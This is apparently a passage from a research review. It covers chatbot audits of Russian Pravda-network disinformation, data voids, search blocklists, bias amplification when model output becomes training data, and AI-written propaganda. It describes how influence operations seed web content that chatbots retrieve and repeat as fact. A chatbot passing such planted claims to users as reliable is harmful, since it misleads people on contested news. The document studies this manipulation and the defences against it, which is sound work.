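The difference in prompts alone does not explain the gap between NewsGuard's 33 per cent and the 5 per cent that Alyukov and colleagues found six weeks later. They included five of NewsGuard's prompts, which produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 of the answers that confirmed a false claim had come from those five prompts, the rate for them would have been only 13 per cent.

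Some of this gap may come from scoring. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it, and that it published neither its full set of prompts nor its scoring rules. The audits also covered different chatbots, and companies may have fixed some failures between audits. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Such a fix improves the next audit's results but doesn't make the system better at handling new false stories.

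In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) argue that earlier audits were too small and criticise the opaque way in which auditors wrote their questions. Greene and Shapiro's own method is a clear improvement, because other researchers can repeat it and nobody picks the questions by hand. But the software writes its 6,000 questions from propaganda and news reports, without any record of what people ask chatbots, so the larger sample makes the results more precise only for that kind of question.

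### Gaps in the news, or manipulation?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain the links to Pravda better than grooming does. They reason that if the network had successfully groomed the chatbots, its sites should appear in answers to all sorts of questions, but they appeared only where other sources were scarce. NPR reports that a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich also found more errors on subjects with many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

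This is good evidence that Pravda has not taken over chatbots generally, but weaker evidence against manipulation. Reliable outlets had not covered the capture of Volnoye because it never happened. Anyone who invents an event creates a data void and is the first to fill it, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids artificially. VIGINUM had seen the Pravda sites do well on narrow searches in 2023, before most chatbots searched the web. The same weakness in search would help the sites with a chatbot.

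Counting links also misses any influence through training, because a model that learned a claim in training could repeat it without citing a source. Alyukov and colleagues cannot rule out that the models invented some of the false answers, but this is less likely because several chatbots made the same mistakes on the same prompts.

Those who worry about the network can argue that averages are the wrong measure, because a propagandist chooses the subject and needs only one that succeeds. Obscure stories can also become famous, and people who hear them may well ask a chatbot about them. A Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 spread false stories about Ukrainian corruption, with details such as a hotel and casino in Cyprus. The stories reached members of the US Congress, including JD Vance, then a senator. Lawfare reports that when NewsGuard tested ten models on these stories, several repeated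 them as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites.

The sceptics' best argument is that a person with a question about a rumour may be better off asking a chatbot than reading a page of search results. In the NPR test, six chatbots answered 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, half of them worded as if the falsehood were true. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time. All of them rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR also checked the first page of ordinary search results, which failed to challenge the falsehood more often than the chatbots did. AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both.

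Alyukov and colleagues add that exaggerating the threat is harmful. The people running Russian campaigns overstate their influence to justify their budgets, and a headline that a third of chatbot answers contain Russian propaganda would help them do so. Alarm about disinformation can also reduce trust in accurate news.

How much harm the network does depends on how often people ask each kind of question, which nobody outside the AI companies knows. Suppose that out of 10 million questions, 100 concern data voids and 100,000 concern the war in general. If a chatbot repeats propaganda in 70 per cent of its answers to the first group and 2 per cent of its answers to the second, it does so 70 times for the data voids and 2,000 times for the war. But if a false story spreads overnight and 100,000 people ask about it before any journalist has checked it, the same 70 per cent rate produces 70,000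 bad answers. Summary figures on how people use chatbots, which Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish, would show which example is closer to the truth.

### Removing the sites from the search

DFRLab considers propaganda in retrieval easier to deal with than propaganda in a model's weights, because a company can block known sites from its chatbot's searches. GDI tried this on Claude with a blocklist of 191 sites, comparing 34 answers produced without the list to 34 matching answers produced with it.

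The list worked as intended. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without it and for only one with it. Yet the answers agreed with the false or contested claims about as often as before. The counts were 10 and 13 out of 34, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

With so few answers, the test could have missed a real benefit. Chance alone would often produce a gap of 10 or even 20 percentage points between two groups of 34, so a list that prevented one bad answer in ten might have appeared to have no effect. GDI still recommends such lists as a partial solution.

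The benefit is likely to be limited, though. A claim that starts on a listed site can reach the chatbot through an unlisted one that has copied it. Demos found material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice behind 437 different links on a group of sites that made one source look like many. The Pravda network has moved to new web addresses several times since VIGINUM exposed it, so someone has to keep the list up to date. Even if every site that mentions Volnoye disappears from the results, the model still has to answer a question that suggests Russia may have taken it.

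Publishing reliable information on a neglected subject may work better than removing propaganda about it. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines should warn users, and the chatbots that rely on their results, when a search returns few reliable sources. They also suggest that search engines work with news organisations to cover such subjects in advance. Journalists cannot write about every village that Russia might falsely claim to have captured, but Mistral did not need an article about Volnoye to answer correctly that there was no evidence for its capture. It found assessments by the Institute for the Study of War, which tracks the front line, and Volnoye was not among the places they listed as recently taken by Russian forces.

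## When AI output becomes training data, 2022 to 2026

Google trained new versions of its translation system on text from the web, where people were posting the system's translations. Its researchers worried that the system would learn from its own output, so they began to watermark translations with a hidden pattern that a program could recognise later. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) treats this as an early case of a general problem, in which a model's output becomes training data for its successors and passes on any bias it contains.

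Training on model output is the last step in the feedback loop. It can worsen, preserve or dilute a bias, depending on how the model selects its answers and how much human work remains in the training data.

### Best guesses and random draws

Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of women who work in healthcare. Nothing in the pictures shows who is a doctor and who is a nurse, but two thirds are labelled "nurse". A program that always gives its best guess will label every new picture "nurse", because that guess is right two times in three. Adding 300 pictures labelled by the program to 300 labelled by people raises the share of "nurse" labels from 67 to 83 per cent.

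A program that labels a random two thirds of the new pictures "nurse" leaves the share at 67 per cent but is right only about 56 per cent of the time. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore choose the program that amplifies the bias.

Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on how far such a bias can grow. Let δ be the most that one round of training adds to the tilt already in the data. If people keep adding examples with the original proportions, and δ does not increase as the data grow, the total amplification never exceeds

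δ × (all new examples per round) / (new human examples per round)

When people label half of the new examples, the limit is 2δ, and when they label a fifth, it is 5δ. These limits hold for any number of rounds because the new human-labeled examples keep moving the data back towards the starting point, and without them there is no limit.

### Dogs, cooks and toxic sentences

They tested this on three tasks, retraining a model each round on a growing collection of data. In the first, half of the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures the model labelled "dog" had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied the labels for 80 per cent of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Its overall accuracy improved because the collection had grown tenfold.

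Gender bias grew much more. The second task used photographs of activities such as cooking, in which about 70 per cent of the people had the label "female". The first model, trained only on human labels, already predicted "female" 90 per cent of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97 per cent when the model labelled 80 per cent of the new pictures and 95 per cent when it labelled half. For activities that mostly showed men, the model came to predict "male" more often.

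Most of this increase came from ordinary training, which added 20 points before any feedback. The 16 rounds of feedback added 5 to 7 more. The rise occurred even in the version where people labelled half of the new pictures, which left human labels on 60 per cent of the final collection.

For the third task, GPT-2 completed sentences for 13 rounds and wrote 80 per cent of the new text. Taori and Hashimoto compared nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the more probable words, with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole.

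| | Sampling, first to last round | Beam search, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions | 14.5% to 14.5% | 14.5% to 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per completion | 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

The quotation marks are a rough measure of repetition, a common fault in GPT-2's writing. As the theory predicts, repetition grew much faster when the model searched for the most probable text. Toxicity did not grow with either method of generating text. Of the human-written sentences used for training, 23 per cent were toxic. GPT-2's output was less toxic, so it diluted the toxicity.

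These results are only partly reassuring about chatbots that sample their words. Even when a model samples at random, it can give nearly the same answer each time if training has made one answer much more probable than the rest. In one of Bai's tests, GPT-4 labelled every pleasant word "white". A model that does this consistently affects later training data in the same way as the program that labels every woman a nurse.

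### How much of the text models write

A simple model shows how the amount of machine-written text matters. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a share s₀ of human text on some subject is biased, models write a share a of the training text, and each model multiplies the biased share of its training text by k when it writes. The biased share in the next round is then

s(t+1) = (1 − a)s₀ + a × k × s(t)

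With s₀ at 10 per cent, a at 0.3 and k at 1.5, the first round gives 7 per cent from human text and 4.5 per cent from models, or 11.5 per cent in total. The next rounds give 12.2 and 12.5 per cent, and the share settles near 12.7 per cent. As long as a × k is below 1, it always settles at (1 − a)s₀ / (1 − ak). Here are the results for other values:

| Share of text that models write | k = 0.6 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
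|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 10% | 10.6% |
| 30% | 8.5% | 10% | 12.7% |
| 60% | 6.3% | 10% | 40% |
| 80% | 3.8% | 10% | Keeps growing |

In the last case a × k is 1.2, so each round adds more than the one before until the bias reaches a limit. For example, the biased share of the text cannot exceed 100 per cent, so k has to fall as that share rises. The first column is close to what happened with GPT-2's toxicity, where 14.5 divided by 23 gives a k of about 0.63.

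Adding new human text lowers *a*, and so does keeping crawls from before chatbots existed. Watermarks and programs that detect machine-written text also lower it if they work. Developers can raise *a* on purpose, as the Olmo 3 team did by using synthetic text for more than half of one training stage. But they can check that text before they use it.

Filtering out biased output lowers k. Post-training can lower it too, though probably more for some biases than for others. GPT-3.5 described African Americans much more favourably than GPT-3 did, but its judgement of people who wrote in African American English hardly changed. If the text that models generate follows the same pattern, k could be well below 1 for open insults and still be 1 or more for prejudice that developers do not look for.

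### Faces that disappeared

Taori and Hashimoto's image models only labeled existing pictures. When a model generates the pictures or text itself, several rounds of training on generated data can also cause model collapse, in which rare cases disappear and the outputs become more alike.

*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) examined how training on AI output affects minority groups. The experiments used two collections of handwritten or photographed digits, coloured to represent two groups of people, and two collections of faces. In one set of tests, each classifier learned from labels produced by the previous one. Over 40 rounds, accuracy on the digits fell by 10 to 15 per cent. In the harder digit collection, the gap between the groups' error rates widened by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

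In other tests, each image generator also learned from its predecessor's pictures. The pictures became useless for training a classifier after 15 rounds with the easier digits, 5 with the harder ones and 1 to 5 with the faces. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the smaller of the two gender groups disappeared from the output.

But the majority did not always take over. In FairFace, the other face collection, the pictures got worse while the groups stayed balanced. The easier digits merged into a shape like an 8, and both colours survived in similar numbers. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict which group will dominate, so a single k for "bias" would describe these generators poorly.

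Using real pictures for half of the training data greatly slowed the decline. The researchers also tried generating extra pictures and choosing equal numbers from each group for training. This made the classifiers fairer on both sets of digits and on CelebA, but not on FairFace, where the generator had produced too few usable faces from six of the seven racial groups to choose from.

A developer could miss all of this by testing each classifier against the previous classifier's labels. In that test, the classifiers that only learned from old labels appeared almost 100 per cent accurate, with no gap between groups. The damage showed up only when classifiers were tested on pictures and labels from the original collection.

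### Ten rounds of political news

AI-generated text can acquire a political slant over repeated rounds of training, even when every round starts from the same news. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on 1,518 American political articles, with equal numbers from outlets rated left, centre and right. GPT-2 then produced a new version of each article by continuing its title and each 64-token piece of its text. The researchers trained the next version of the model only on these generated articles, and repeated the process for ten rounds. A classifier that was accurate on real news judged each article's leaning.

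Before this training, 46.8 per cent of the articles GPT-2 wrote were right-leaning, 47.9 per cent were centrist and about 5 per cent were left-leaning. After training on the balanced articles, the right-leaning share was 53.7 per cent. It rose to 67.6 per cent by the sixth round and then levelled off. In one story about Donald Trump's immigration policy, every rewriting replaced the original's "undocumented immigrants" with "illegal immigrants".

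The researchers had GPT-2 always choose the most probable next word so that others could reproduce the results. This is close to the best guessing that Taori and Hashimoto expect to amplify bias, and GPT-2 might have drifted less if it had sampled its words instead. The articles also became largely incoherent by the tenth round. Because the classifier was trained on real journalism, its classifications of garbled text are less trustworthy than those of the early rounds.

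When Wang and colleagues put a random tenth of the real articles back into each round, only 41.9 per cent of the output leaned right after ten rounds. When they instead kept all the earlier training data, the figure was 42.7 per cent. They concluded in the first version of their paper that both methods work against bias amplification.

The later version adds an experiment that complicates this. GPT-2 was first trained only on centrist articles, and a tenth of them were reused in every round. The text stayed readable, but the share of centrist output rose from 72.9 to 88.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues count this as amplification, which it is when measured against an even political split, but it also brought the output closer to the training articles, which were all centrist. Reusing human text can keep a model from drifting away from its source, but if the source is one-sided, it also moves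 the output towards that side.

Wang and colleagues also argue that growing bias and declining quality have different causes inside the model. Of the 9,216 GPT-2 neurons they examined, 3,243 had weights that changed along with bias, 1,033 had weights that changed along with quality, and 389 were in both groups. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the overlap fits their view. This evidence is only correlational, because they did not change any neurons to see what happened.

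### Biographies in 2026

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with a newer small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and looked at gender and jobs. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies and trained on them for five rounds.

The model wrote biographies in two ways. In one, it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so people had still written about half of the text. In the other, it read three real biographies as examples and wrote a complete new one. The researchers also compared restarting from an earlier model in each round with continuing to train the latest one. They sampled each word instead of always taking the most probable one.

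To measure bias, researchers gave the model real biographies and asked it to choose between two related jobs, such as nurse and physician. The bias score summarises how much the model's performance differed between men and women in the same profession. It rose from 10.3 for the original model to 13.2 after training on the human biographies.

| Round | Restart, real openings | Restart, whole biographies | Continue, real openings | Continue, whole biographies |
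|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 17.4 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 18.2 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 19.7 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 17.9 | 18.9 | 19.4 | 13.5 |

The score rose in the first round in all four versions, while results on a general knowledge test barely changed. This is good evidence for the researchers' main claim that bias can get worse before a developer notices any general decline. Over five rounds, the model that continued from real openings became better at recognising female nurses than male ones, and male professors than female ones, in line with the stereotypes that nurses are women and professors are men.

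The evidence that the bias keeps building up is weaker. In the last column, it peaked in the second round and then fell almost to where it began. By then the model scored 24.6 per cent on the knowledge test, about the same as guessing, so the smaller gap may only mean that it had become bad at recognising everyone's job. Other measures also gave mixed results with real openings and continued training. The score on one test of gender bias doubled, while the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotyped version ended slightly below its starting point.

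In both this study and that of Wang and colleagues, perplexity kept improving as the bias grew. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and text written by a similar model is easy to predict. Developers who rely on perplexity could mistake narrower training data for progress.

All these experiments used small models and far more machine-written text than a commercial corpus is likely to contain on most subjects. They show that amplification through training is possible and often happens when human text is scarce, but they do not give a value of k for a current chatbot.

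### People who learn from a biased AI

The limit Taori and Hashimoto proved assumes that people keep producing text and labels with the original bias. If people learn from models, the bias in the data they produce can change too. Glickman and Sharot tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024).

In the first experiment, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers classified groups as "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

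The program amplified the bias because its training answers were unreliable. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced that tilt, but when they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. This matches the example of the nurses, since a program that cannot tell the cases apart does best by always choosing the more common label.

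A new group of people then did the task with the program. On each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the program's, and could change theirs. The researchers were mainly interested in the first answers. The share of these that were "more sad" rose from 49.9 per cent before people worked with the program to an average of 56.3 per cent with it, and reached 61.4 per cent in the final block of trials. People who saw other participants' answers instead of the program's showed no clear change.

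Both the program's answers and its AI label contributed to the increase in bias. When told that the program was another person, people still became more biased, but less so, reaching 55.3 per cent in the final block. People who saw human answers labelled as AI reached 54.6 per cent.

The original 3-point tilt had therefore grown to about 6 points in people who had never met the first group. The experiment did not go on to train another program on the second group's answers. The setting also made the bias easier to learn, because outside a laboratory few people see the same biased judgement hundreds of times in a row on a question they find hard.

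Accurate programs had the opposite effect. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points while they worked with an accurate program. A program that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points, and in a longer follow-up their average bias reached 5 points. People thought the accurate program had influenced them more, although the two programs had equally large effects.

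Glickman and Sharot also tested a social stereotype with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. When asked for a photograph of a financial manager, it produced a white man 85 per cent of the time. In the United States, men of all races hold about 44 per cent of these jobs. A hundred participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. At first they chose white men about 32 per cent of the time. That share rose among those who then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures, but not in a control group that saw abstract patterns.

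This result agrees with the earlier image-search experiments, and the study used output from a program that people use to make advertisements and presentations. Like those experiments, it did not track what participants later published.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

A propagandist can choose the slant and have a model write the text. DC Weekly looked like an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied what changed when the site adopted AI, using 22,889 articles, almost everything it published between April and November 2023.

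Until September 2023, the site mostly copied stories word for word from other outlets, such as RT and the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit, and replaced the outlet's name with its own. From 20 September, its articles had new wording but kept the facts, quotations and pictures of stories from Fox News or Russian state media. One included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others accidentally contained notes on the instructions, such as one saying that the article "favors Republicans and Trump". The operators also had AI score stories for importance, probably to help decide which to use.

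The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the earlier period. The site also covered a wider range of topics, perhaps because the operators could now give any outlet's story the slant they wanted. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the older ones. Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that the operators made other changes at the same time, such as hiring staff. The Hamas attack on Israel in October also explains some of the added international news. But the new wording and the leaked notes leave little doubt that the operators used AI.

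The change matters for training data because filters that remove duplicates would probably catch most of the copied articles but miss the rewritten ones. Wack and colleagues searched for passages from the rewritten articles and found no matches, but how a filter would treat those articles is still an inference. The researchers showed that the operators published AI-written propaganda. They did not look for the articles in a training corpus or test whether any model had learned from them.

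### Links from Wikipedia, X and hundreds of other sites

People with no connection to the Pravda network also help it by linking to its articles. *Link by link* (2025), a report by ISD, a London-based organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found 919 outside sites that had linked to the network's articles between July 2024 and July 2025. The researchers read one page from each of the 303 sites that published in English. On 81 per cent of these pages, the writer treated the Pravda article as a credible source. On another 11 per cent, the writer mentioned only that the article was Russian, and on only 3 per cent did the writer explain that it came from an influence operation.

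More than three quarters of the sites published mainly commentary, but *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes* also cited Pravda as if it were reliable. A page can cite an unreliable source for a true statement, so the 81 per cent figure does not measure how many pages contained false claims.

A developer who blocked Pravda's addresses could still collect the network's claims from such pages, because the blocklist would not cover *Politico*. ISD did not check whether any training corpus included the pages. It is more concerned about search, because search engines treat a link as a sign of trust even when the writer is debunking the article. The links could make a chatbot more likely to retrieve Pravda pages, although the study did not measure whether their ranking changed.

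Some links to Pravda sites on X appear in warnings. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst examined 153 Community Notes, which users write to add context to misleading posts, that referred to the network's sites. About 110 of them gave evidence against a claim. A simple count of links would have included these notes as signs of the network's success. But posts promoting the network were far more common. A limited sample from January to early March 2025 contained 2,018 posts that promoted its main web address.

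Wikipedia is the most plausible route into training data, because developers value its text and often include it. DFRLab and CheckFirst counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites in 44 language editions, including 922 in Russian, 580 in Ukrainian and 133 in English. Many were sources for biographies or timelines of the war. Ukrainian editors had also cited the sites in articles that recorded Russian military losses, information the Kremlin is unlikely to want a model to learn.

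The number of links therefore measures how often editors relied on the network, but not how much of its message reached Wikipedia's readers. DFRLab and CheckFirst did not check whether the sentences supported by those links entered a training corpus. In the same investigation, ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini directed users to the network's pages without warning them, but the chatbots could have found those pages through a web search rather than training data.
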